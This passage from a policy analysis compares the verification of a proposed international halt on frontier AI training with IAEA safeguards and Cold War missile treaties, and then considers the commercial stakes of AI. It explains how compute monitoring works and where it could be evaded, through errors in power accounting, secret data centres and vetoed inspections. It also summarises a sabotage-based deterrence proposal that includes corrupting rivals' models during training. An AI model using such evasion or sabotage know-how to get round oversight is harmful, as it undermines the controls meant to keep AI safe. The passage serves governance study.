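| Declaration | Amount, form and place of all peaceful nuclear material | Place, type, number, serial numbers and connections of chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, updated every 90 days |
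| Production | Full accounting starts once uranium is pure enough for fuel or enrichment | Monitoring starts when factories make the processor and memory, and continues until installation |
| Movement | Reports of shipments, imports and exports | 14 days' notice, and no transfer without approval |
| Between visits | Seals, cameras and sensors | Continuous checks by inspectors, cameras, and sensors for power, heat and network traffic |
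| Use | Evidence that material stays in peaceful activities | Operators declare what their chips compute, and inspectors have some of the work rerun |
| Disposal | Safeguards end when material is used up or unrecoverable | Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction |
| Failed checks | Report to the Board of Governors, then to the Security Council | Chips switched off until inspectors can verify their use |

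Counting the chips in a known data centre is easier than measuring plutonium because chips are separate objects with serial numbers. The register therefore has no equivalent of the 1 percent error in measuring plutonium. The draft also directs monitors to the few factories that make the chips, and halts production at any factory they cannot track. A later section discusses whether governments can control chips as they control uranium.

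Checking how people use the chips is much harder. Plutonium has to leave its container before anyone can make a bomb from it, but an operator can switch a chip from answering questions to training a new model without moving it. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running existing models does, so the limit would make large training runs impractical while leaving existing models usable. It would stop working if researchers found a way to train over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts research.

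The nearest equivalent of conversion time in AI is the time an operator would need to complete a forbidden training run on declared chips. At half speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours and 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in about 23 days. Inspectors who visited monthly might therefore arrive after the run had finished. These short times justify the draft's demand for continuous monitoring, which is stricter than normal safeguards practice.

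Inspectors could estimate a site's total computation from its power use and compare it with the work the operator declared, but measurement error would be a problem here too. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an error of 1 percent could hide the work of 1,000 chips, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. As at Rokkasho, a larger site produces a larger error, while the amount that matters stays fixed. To rule out a single forbidden run in a year, inspectors would need either accounts accurate to well under a tenth of a percent or a second method that does not depend on totals, such as the slow cables.

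IAEA safeguards have no equivalent of the proposed rule that chips be switched off if their use cannot be verified. The IAEA cannot order a country to shut down a reactor that the agency cannot inspect. Under the rule, owners would lose the use of their chips if verification failed, so they would have a strong reason to help make it work. The rule would also make the treaty much more expensive at the start. Scher and colleagues expect that, until remote monitoring is secure, inspectors would have to be on site continuously or the chips would have to stay off.

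The draft says its executive council is modelled on "the NPT's Board of Governors", but the Board belongs to the IAEA, and the NPT has no governing body. The council also only loosely resembles the Board, which has 35 member countries and can decide by vote, while the council has two members with a veto each. In 1993, China cast one of the two votes against reporting North Korea, which would have been enough to block the report under the draft's rules.

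The precedent is weakest for the United States and China. Like the other three nuclear-weapon states in the NPT, they let the IAEA inspect only civilian facilities that they choose to offer, and they can withdraw material from inspection. The agency's findings on the five for 2024 therefore covered only "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Safeguards show that well over a hundred countries will accept routine foreign inspection of a valuable industry, but not that either of the two leading countries in AI would accept inspection of its entire industry.

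### Which methods exist and how long the others would take

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework to identify what AI inspectors would have to establish. They would have to confirm that declared computing happened as the operator described and obeyed the rules, that declared data centres did no other computing, and that no undeclared data centres exist. A cheat will choose whichever check is weakest. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a violation at a declared site but only a 40 percent chance at a secret one, the system as a whole would have about a 40 percent chance of catching a cheat. A later section covers secret sites.

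Baker and colleagues identify six largely separate ways to check compliance. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The other three are security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power.

The traffic recorders could let inspectors check a computation without seeing a company's secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes a design in which the recorders capture evidence of what the chips did. The company keeps this evidence and gives inspectors only signed "hashes", short codes calculated from the data that would change if anyone altered it. Inspectors can later pick pieces of the evidence at random, which the company must feed into a secure computer that both sides trust. The computer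 checks them against the hashes and reports only what the parties have agreed to disclose. The hashes work somewhat like IAEA seals, since inspectors can use them to detect tampering without seeing the contents.

In the Oxford-led study *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that nobody could yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. The table combines their estimates with those of the other two groups.

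| Method | Condition in 2025 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Usable with little preparation; reliability uncertain | Short |
| Recorders and sensors outside the chips | Few tested designs; open questions about large-scale use | Possibly several months to build and install |
| Security features already in some chips | On the market, but probably open to hacking | Short to switch on, longer to make secure |
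| New monitoring features inside chips | Research stage | Two to five years to develop, then one to four to fit or replace chips |
| A complete system for data centres | Does not exist | About five years |

These estimates are less independent than they look. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worked on both of the main studies, and Scher contributed to the Oxford one. The figures for new features inside chips come from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues, and Aarne also contributed to the Oxford study. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues did not shorten the estimate because they said they knew of no significant progress since the report.

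For the Oxford estimate, Harack and colleagues assumed difficult conditions, in which developers could spread training over many small data centres, methods would improve quickly, and intelligence agencies and armed forces would use AI for secret work. The estimate still depends on governments wanting the system enough to pay for it, and the five years count from when work begins. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, which suggests that serious work has barely begun.

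The studies also cover less than MIRI's draft would ban. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running at half speed for three months would perform about 8 × 10^24 operations, eight times the draft's cap, and the draft requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Inspectors could plausibly use the methods they describe to verify a ban on the largest training runs, but there is much less reason to think inspectors could enforce the draft's lower limits. Baker and colleagues warn that power sensors would probably miss small-scale activity because it would fall within the margin of error.

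They also don't think any fixed limit on computation could last indefinitely, because chips keep getting cheaper and methods more efficient. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced systems long enough for society to build defences against them. They say governments could gain more time by restricting chip production and perhaps expensive research, and call this a "costly option". MIRI's draft makes that option central because its drafters want a halt that could last for decades and doubt that defences would be enough.

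### An agency to supervise AI or to stop it

The best-known proposal for an AI agency based on the IAEA would let frontier development continue. In May 2023 OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and two colleagues suggested an international authority for projects above some threshold of capability or computation. It would inspect AI systems, require audits, and test whether developers met safety standards. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed combining such an agency with a shared international research centre like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

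This "IAEA for AI" would resemble the IAEA more than a halt would. The IAEA promotes the technology it inspects, and a country under safeguards may enrich uranium if it declares the work. Companies and governments would find supervision much easier to accept than a halt, because they could keep developing AI and earning money from it. A halt would need many of the same registers, factory monitors and on-site inspectors, but would use them to enforce a ban on development that an "IAEA for AI" would license.

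The inspectors' job would be simpler under a halt, because they would only need to find out whether anyone was carrying out a large training run without an exemption. An agency that supervised continued development would also have to decide whether each new model was safe, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Baker and colleagues note that a rule based on computation or test scores may miss the danger a government cares about, and that existing tests of AI risks are limited. The IAEA does not face this problem, because physicists know how much plutonium makes a bomb. The consultants of 1946 likewise expected a flat ban on national uranium mines to make inspection simpler.

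Supervision would also leave less time to respond than a halt would if a country expelled the inspectors. The country would already have its most advanced models, the chips to train better ones, and staff experienced in training them, much as a country with a declared enrichment plant already has the hardest part of a bomb programme. A halt that kept existing chips would share some of this weakness, but it would at least stop countries from getting closer to superintelligence while the agreement held.

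In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines how feasible 24 of the IAEA's tools would be for AI, without taking a side on whether to create an equivalent agency. She thinks researchers could soon build a public database of news, company announcements and chip shipments, like the one IAEA analysts use to check what countries report. She considers voluntary reports from AI companies moderately feasible. She rates the feasibility of a full inventory of data-centre hardware as low for now, because it would need a central body with the power to demand it. That inventory is the first step of MIRI's plan, and a supervising agency would probably need one too.

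The overlap suggests a compromise in which governments build the registers and monitoring devices first, and decide later whether to use them for supervision or a halt. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives one reason they might agree to start: the newer tools could make rules credible without forcing countries or companies to expose their secrets. The risk is that AI keeps advancing in the meantime. Scher and colleagues warn that the more capable models become before a halt begins, the harder monitoring will be, because inspectors may then have to control inference too. If development continued under supervision for the five years that verification might take, inspectors would probably be ready for the models of 2025 but find those of 2030 much harder to monitor.

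## The US–Soviet missile treaties

IAEA safeguards apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons, but a halt on AI would have to restrain the two leading powers first. The closest precedent is the series of treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missiles. Each side checked the other's compliance without using an international agency.

| Treaty | What it limited | Main checks | What it left out | End |
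|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Warheads per missile; bombers | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites | Defences against shorter-range missiles | US withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections, monitors at factory gates | Missiles on ships and aircraft | US withdrew in 2019 |
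| START I, 1991 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their "accountable" warheads | Data exchange, test data, inspections | Most bombs on bombers; stored warheads | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Data exchange, up to 18 inspections a year | Stored warheads; short-range weapons | Expired in February 2026 |

### SALT I and what satellites could see

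The United States had stopped adding long-range missiles in 1967, while the Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based ones a year, according to *SALT 1*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One of them, the Interim Agreement, barred both sides from starting new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles after 1 July. This left the United States with 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union with 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The United States could have up to 710 launch tubes on its submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950, provided each side scrapped older launchers in exchange.

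The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph them. A silo is a deep concrete shaft that takes months to build. Missiles and warheads were harder to count, because a spare missile can be stored in a shed and its nose cone hides the warheads. Each government monitored the other with its own "national technical means" (satellites, sensors and signals intelligence). Both promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), as published by FAS, did not require either side to change existing construction practices to meet the second promise, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. The two sides took questions about compliance to a joint commission.

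The two sides also failed to agree on what made a missile "heavy", although the agreement forbade converting silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones. The American delegation announced that it would treat any missile much larger than the existing light ones as heavy. The Soviet Union later put the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced, into silos for light missiles without breaking any rule it had accepted. MIRI's draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex, so the same kind of dispute could arise over that definition.

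### Multiplying warheads under a freeze

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. By 1970 the United States was deploying MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. A country could therefore add warheads without adding launchers.

The American Minuteman force shows the effect. It had 1,000 silos, and before 1970 each held a missile with one warhead. By July 1975 it consisted of 450 missiles with one warhead and 550 with up to three, according to Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*:

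(450 × 1) + (550 × 3) = 2,100 warheads

The force had more than doubled its warheads without adding any silos. The Soviet Union went further, with 308 SS-18 missiles that could carry up to ten warheads each, or 3,080 in all.

This growth also made a surprise attack more tempting. To assign two warheads to each of the 1,054 American silos, Soviet planners would have needed 2,108 single-warhead missiles, more than they had, but only 211 missiles with ten warheads each. According to a Department of Defense history, a couple of hundred such missiles could have destroyed the most accurate part of the American arsenal.

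Between mid-1972 and January 1981, American long-range forces grew from 5,700 warheads to 9,000 and Soviet ones from 2,500 to 7,000, according to Pentagon figures that FAS reproduces. Norris and Cochran, who count more generously, put the Soviet total at about 11,500 in 1989.

Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had predicted this in 1969, warning that leaving a weapon unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels" (Kieninger, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, 2016). Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to keep the American lead in MIRVs. Kissinger correctly told senators that the lead in warheads would last for the five years of the agreement, but the Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and had closed most of the gap by 1981. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited launchers for missiles with several warheads,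 but the US Senate never approved it.

MIRI's draft likewise caps the computation in a training run but sets no overall limit on the computation used to run existing models. Scher and colleagues mention early signs that developers can improve results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. If a treaty blocked larger training runs, companies would have good reason to use their chips this way. The draft's research ban might slow the search for better ways to do this, but factories could keep making more chips under supervision. Monitoring would therefore need to cover what existing models can do as well as how large new ones are.

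### The ABM Treaty and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The other SALT I agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each side to 200 interceptors at two sites, and later to 100 at one. Both sides agreed to stay vulnerable because a country that could shoot down most of a retaliatory strike might be tempted to attack first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through its defenses.

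Interceptors are fairly quick to build, but the large radars that guide them take years. The treaty therefore restricted radars too. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they would be least useful for defending the interior.

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty allowed. The Reagan administration called it a violation. The Soviet Union let members of the US Congress visit the unfinished site in 1987, agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, and admitted the following month that it had broken the treaty. It had probably wanted an early-warning radar and built it inland because building on the remote north-eastern edge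 of the country would have cost far more.

Satellites detected a serious violation well before the radar could operate, but the photographs did not establish what the building was for, and the argument over its purpose lasted six years. The delay did little military harm. A similar delay over a data centre would be far more dangerous, because a large site could finish a forbidden training run in days or weeks.

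### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, a month before SALT I. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors, and satellite images cannot show whether a building is a weapons laboratory or a vaccine plant. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s. Biopreparat and the military institutes together employed tens of thousands of people.

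In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

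The Soviet government largely kept to SALT I, whose missile limits satellites could check. In the same years and under the same leaders, it broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no way to check compliance. This comparison is some of the best historical evidence for the value of verification, but it is not a clean test, because SALT I was also easier to keep: it allowed much of what the Soviet Union wanted to build.

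MIRI's rules on large chip clusters resemble SALT I, since many of the sites are visible from outside. Its ban on research looks more like the Biological Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence community would probably notice a secret effort with many researchers and AI chips, but might miss a few people working on ordinary computers. Biopreparat is a reason to doubt that even a large effort would be noticed, because it was very large and outsiders took more than fifteen years to learn its extent. A secret AI project would still need computing power to turn its ideas into a superintelligence, so inspectors would have a second chance to catch it, unless the new methods needed very little computing power.

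The draft also relies on whistleblowers like Pasechnik. Member states would have to offer them and their families asylum, and contracts could not forbid anyone to report a violation. The draft cites a 1949 American law that lets the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families. Pasechnik's case shows that an insider can expose what satellites miss, but that many years may pass before one comes forward.

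### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty went further than SALT I by abolishing a whole class of missile. By 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 of these missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. It was also the first US–Soviet missile treaty to let inspectors onto the other side's territory. FAS reports that American teams carried out at least 452 inspections, in addition to permanent monitoring at one factory.

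The permanent monitors were stationed at a plant in Votkinsk, in the Urals, because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a similar-looking missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railway cars. The clearest difference was in the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how the two sides dealt with this. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its exits and perimeter around the clock. They weighed and measured any railway car big enough to hold a banned missile and used an imaging device to see the length of the missile inside its canister. Eight times a year they could choose a canister and have it opened, but they could not enter the plant. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at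 a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The arrangement could last up to 13 years.

MIRI cites the INF inspectors as a precedent for monitoring chip factories. The precedent shows that rivals will accept permanent foreign inspectors at a working arms plant. But those inspectors could stay outside the plant because a missile is too big to smuggle out unseen. Monitors at a chip plant would have to follow chips through production and packaging, so the owner would have to let them much closer to its trade secrets than either government let the INF inspectors.

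### Counting warheads in START I

START I finally limited warheads, to 6,000 for each side. Missiles radio measurements, called telemetry, to the ground during test flights. Analysts can use telemetry to work out how much a missile can carry and how many warheads it releases. The treaty banned encrypting most telemetry and required each side to give the other its recordings. The two governments also exchanged data on the number, type and location of their weapons. Inspectors could then choose a missile and check that it held no more warheads than the treaty's rules assigned to its type.

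START I limited each side to 6,000 "accountable" warheads, but the United States could keep about 9,000 because the treaty's rules undercounted them. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead no matter how many bombs it could carry. An assessment of the planned treaty, available on the FAS website, estimated that the two sides' combined long-range warheads would fall from 23,300 in 1990 to 16,000 in 1998, a cut of 31 percent, although supporters often advertised 50 percent. Even so, START I reduced the arsenals, which SALT I had not done. New START later counted the actual warheads on each deployed missile, but still counted each bomber as one warhead.

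Sharing telemetry is the nearest Cold War equivalent to showing a rival the records of a training run. MIRI's draft treaty goes further, requiring anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to give the treaty's staff access to all the training code and data. Telemetry showed how a missile performed but was not enough to build one, whereas someone with the code, the data and enough chips could largely reproduce the model. To limit this risk, the draft requires supervised access and forbids inspectors to take data away.

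### How the treaties ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 because it wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, a treaty that would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles. The two countries therefore lost both the limit on missile defences and their best chance to correct their failure in 1972 to limit multiple warheads.

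Inspections under the INF Treaty ended as planned in June 2001, but the missile ban continued, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. From at least 2013, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty, chiefly with a new cruise missile, according to NTI's summary of the treaty. Russia denied the accusations. The United States withdrew in 2019, partly because China had never joined and had built many missiles of the banned type.

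New START inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, three years before it expired. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend the treaty mainly to the war in Ukraine and to American worries that China's nuclear build-up had made the US arsenal too small.

China's part in the last two cases suggests that countries outside an agreement between two powers can undermine it. The same problem came up in 1972, when the Soviet delegation claimed the right to more submarines if America's NATO allies built more of theirs, and the Americans rejected the claim. MIRI's draft tries to avoid the problem by denying AI chips to countries that don't join.

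The ABM and INF treaties had no expiry date, and each lasted about 30 years. That is encouraging for an AI halt, which might need to last decades, because few critics would expect one to last even 30 years. When the treaties ended, both countries still had nuclear deterrents, and no war followed. But if an AI halt ended before researchers had solved alignment, the race to superintelligence would start again, probably with better chips.

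### Whether deterrence did the restraining

Sceptics can accept this history and still argue that the fear of mutual destruction restrained both sides, and that the treaties only recorded what each would have done anyway.

SALT I fits this explanation fairly well. Kissinger told senators in 1972 that agreement had become possible because each country could destroy the other, which gave them "a sort of interdependence for survival". The American limits matched forces that the Pentagon had chosen long before anyone thought of arms control, according to Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. Nixon told his advisers in 1971 that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves", and he gave up very little on launchers. The freeze may have restrained the Soviet Union more, because it had been adding silos quickly. But the Soviet Union was about to shift its effort to better missiles, so nobody knows how many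 more silos it would have built.

The ABM Treaty is a mixed case. In the fifteen years after leaving it, the United States deployed only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed. Cost and technical difficulty had probably done much to limit deployment while the treaty was in force. The treaty may still have mattered in the 1970s and 1980s, when each side feared that the other would make a breakthrough.

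Deterrence explains the INF Treaty poorly, because the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other both in 1983, when the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe, and in 1987, when the two countries agreed to scrap them. Between those years, the Soviet leadership changed and relations with Washington improved. The treaty then let each side verify that the other was destroying its missiles. Deterrence could not have done this, though it is a more modest role than forcing an unwilling government to disarm.

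Deterrence also failed to stop the arms race. In 1972 Kissinger described the threat of mutual destruction as an accomplished fact, yet the Soviet Union more than quadrupled its long-range warheads over the next 17 years, according to Norris and Cochran's figures. Fear of retaliation may have stopped governments from using nuclear weapons, but a halt on frontier AI would have to stop them from building it.

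### Sabotage as an alternative to a treaty

Some writers on AI take deterrence as the main lesson of the Cold War. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in it that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because it could let the rival dominate everyone or, if the rival lost control of it, kill everyone. Each power would therefore sabotage its rivals' most threatening projects, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage anyone from starting one.

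Their ladder of responses begins with spying and covert interference, such as corrupting a model during training. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then missile strikes and, finally, wider hostilities. They think such attacks would be hard to prevent. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build, could cost several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

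"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. It argues that a treaty without verification would be "toothless", since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs no long negotiations, because governments only have to recognise that they can disable each other's projects.

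Hendrycks and colleagues expect Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to delay superintelligence "much as mutual assured destruction once restrained the nuclear arms race", but that race continued for many years after each side could destroy the other. Nuclear deterrence threatened punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a government to strike before anyone has attacked it, based on its own estimate of what a foreign computer is doing. The raids on Iraqi and Iranian nuclear sites are closer precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

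In 2024, before the MAIM paper appeared, ControlAI raised the main objection of principle to relying on deterrence, arguing that the Cold War's near misses show how fragile it is. ControlAI prefers the checks that began with SALT because they let each side see what the other was doing. Sabotage could make near misses more likely, since a data centre that failed for ordinary reasons might appear to have been attacked.

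MIRI's drafters can also answer the charge that a moratorium is unenforceable, because their treaty includes both inspections and the threat of force. They think gathering chips in declared sites would make the threat more believable, since other countries would know what to disable. The charge remains strong against simpler proposals, and against this one until the inspection methods exist. But secret projects would undermine MAIM as much as they would a treaty, because a government cannot sabotage a project it has not found.

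The two positions are closer than they appear. Hendrycks and colleagues praise the ABM Treaty for keeping both sides vulnerable and want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify data centres. They also recommend inspections, so that countries do not attack sites that only run consumer services, and suggest shared off-switches. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, whereas MIRI wants a halt that could last that long. The most useful thing a treaty adds is an agreed limit. MIRI's draft prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP, but under MAIM each government decides for itself which foreign project is too dangerous, and its rival has to guess what it will tolerate.

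### Why MIRI changed its model

MIRI's first draft, which accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, put a new International Superintelligence Agency in charge, but the November version dropped the agency.

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China, with room for others |
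| Decisions | Mostly by majority, with no veto | By consensus, so each member has a veto |
| Policy and budget | The budget and overall policy go to a conference of all members, with one vote each | The council decides |
| Training runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The agency reviews them; 30 days of silence means approval | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| Information about declared runs | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to both the United States and China |
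| Inspections of suspected secret sites | Agency staff, after a majority vote | Inspectors acceptable to both sides, after both council members agree |

Under the September rules, eight of the fifteen council members could have ordered an inspection of an American or Chinese military site over that country's objection. The dispute over Baruch's veto clause suggests that neither power would be likely to accept this. Scher and colleagues say the new structure reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". They expect the United States and China to trust only their own analysis, so each would run its own verification and receive everything the treaty's technical staff learned. They cite the INF and START treaties, which likewise made each government responsible for checking the other.

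The change makes the draft more realistic, and the missile treaties are a better precedent for it than the IAEA. But those treaties gave each side a fixed right to inspect declared sites, with no need for a council vote or anyone's approval. The November draft also requires no approval at declared data centres, where inspectors would have continuous access, but the accused power could veto an inspection of a suspected secret site.

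START I had much the same gap, since a government could refuse inspectors access to a site it had not declared. The gap mattered less for missiles because satellites could find silos and bases, and a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between arsenals of thousands. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s. Running at half speed, such a site would reach the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than two and a half days, so the veto would keep inspectors out of the sites that satellites are most likely to miss.

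## AI's commercial value

The missile treaties limited products that only governments bought. Boeing earned money building Minuteman missiles, but when Washington decided to buy fewer, no other customers were affected. Frontier AI has millions of paying customers, and investors have bet trillions of dollars on its future. Critics of the nuclear comparison argue that having so many customers and investors would make a halt far harder to agree on and keep than any nuclear treaty.

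### A technology with uses in every industry

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI has too many uses to be governed like nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology has been the bomb. AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across the whole economy, as electricity is. They would govern AI through standards bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, and they think work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from better ideas.

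The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, compares AI to industrialisation. The Industrial Revolution also produced terrible weapons, and free societies restricted those weapons without giving governments control of every factory. Patel would likewise ban particular destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks. He was arguing against a government takeover of AI companies, but his reasoning also counts against a halt, which would stop a whole line of development to prevent one of its possible results.

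Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty could count and cap. The same model might help a lawyer, a phishing scammer and a protein designer on a single day, and an inspector would see no change in anyone's inventory. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of this part of the paper.)

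Together these arguments make a strong objection. If nobody can separate dangerous AI from profitable AI, a ban would cost every industry something. Some of the world's richest companies would lose out, as well as governments that count on AI for growth, and they could block a treaty or weaken it once it existed.

The objection is stronger against controls on AI in general than against a halt. An existing model can do all three jobs in Dodge and Hochberg's example, and most halt proposals would let it keep doing them. Patel's remedy applies when a person misuses the system, but advocates of a halt mainly fear a system that nobody controls. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its maker a lasting advantage, which would make it more like nuclear weapons, although they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

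### The money at stake in late 2026

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The table lists this and other measures of commercial interest in frontier AI.

| Measure | Amount |
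|---|---|
| Anthropic's market value, 19 November | $1.75 trillion |
| The same, 4 December | About $2.2 trillion |
| Nvidia's market value, November | $3.6 trillion |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September | $17 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue at its November rate | About $50 billion a year |
| Anthropic's commitments to computing and data centres | $895 billion, with $70 billion due within a year |

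Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, based on figures in Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). They make sense only if the company expects to grow much larger. Recent growth explains that expectation. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

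Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes a profit. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and it returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and that its revenue has barely grown for two months. A halt would therefore mostly cost investors expected profits rather than current ones.

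This does not weaken the opposition, because shareholders who paid for future growth lose money when that growth is cancelled. On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent and those of the data-centre company CoreWeave 12 percent, partly because of the news about OpenAI and partly because of a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive. News of a halt would be far worse for both companies.

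Governments also have a stake in AI's commercial value. Dodge and Hochberg recall that Vice President Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The previous month, President Trump had announced Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for AI infrastructure, although spending has fallen well behind the plan.

### Models in use and models still to come

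Most halt proposals would give up only the value of models more capable than today's. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay based on how much data its models process for them. MIRI's draft treaty would let that business continue.

A rough calculation shows how little of Anthropic's share price this protects. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Suppose that revenue stayed at that level for good, that Anthropic eventually kept 30 percent of it as profit, and that investors paid 20 times yearly profit for the shares:

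$68 billion × 0.3 × 20 = $408 billion

That is about a fifth of the company's value on 4 December. The assumptions are generous for a company that is losing money, and investors are paying mainly for expected growth.

Some of that growth could happen under a halt as more businesses learned to use existing models, but how much would depend on the supply of chips. The draft lets its council limit yearly chip production to a level meant to let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly. Companies that had promised hundreds of billions of dollars for new data centres might then be paying for capacity they could not fill.

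Revenue also seems to depend on having better models. Forlini reports that OpenAI's stall was partly due to the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. But disappointed customers can now switch to a competitor's better model, and during a halt no company would be releasing better ones. Companies would also save the cost of training successors.

MIRI's cap on training would be set below the size of current frontier runs, so a company without a frontier model could not legally train one. This would protect today's leading companies from new competitors, and they might therefore earn steadier profits during a halt even as their share prices collapsed. That gives them some reason to accept a halt, though everyone else would have reason to object to its terms.

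### What nuclear restraint cost in lost profit

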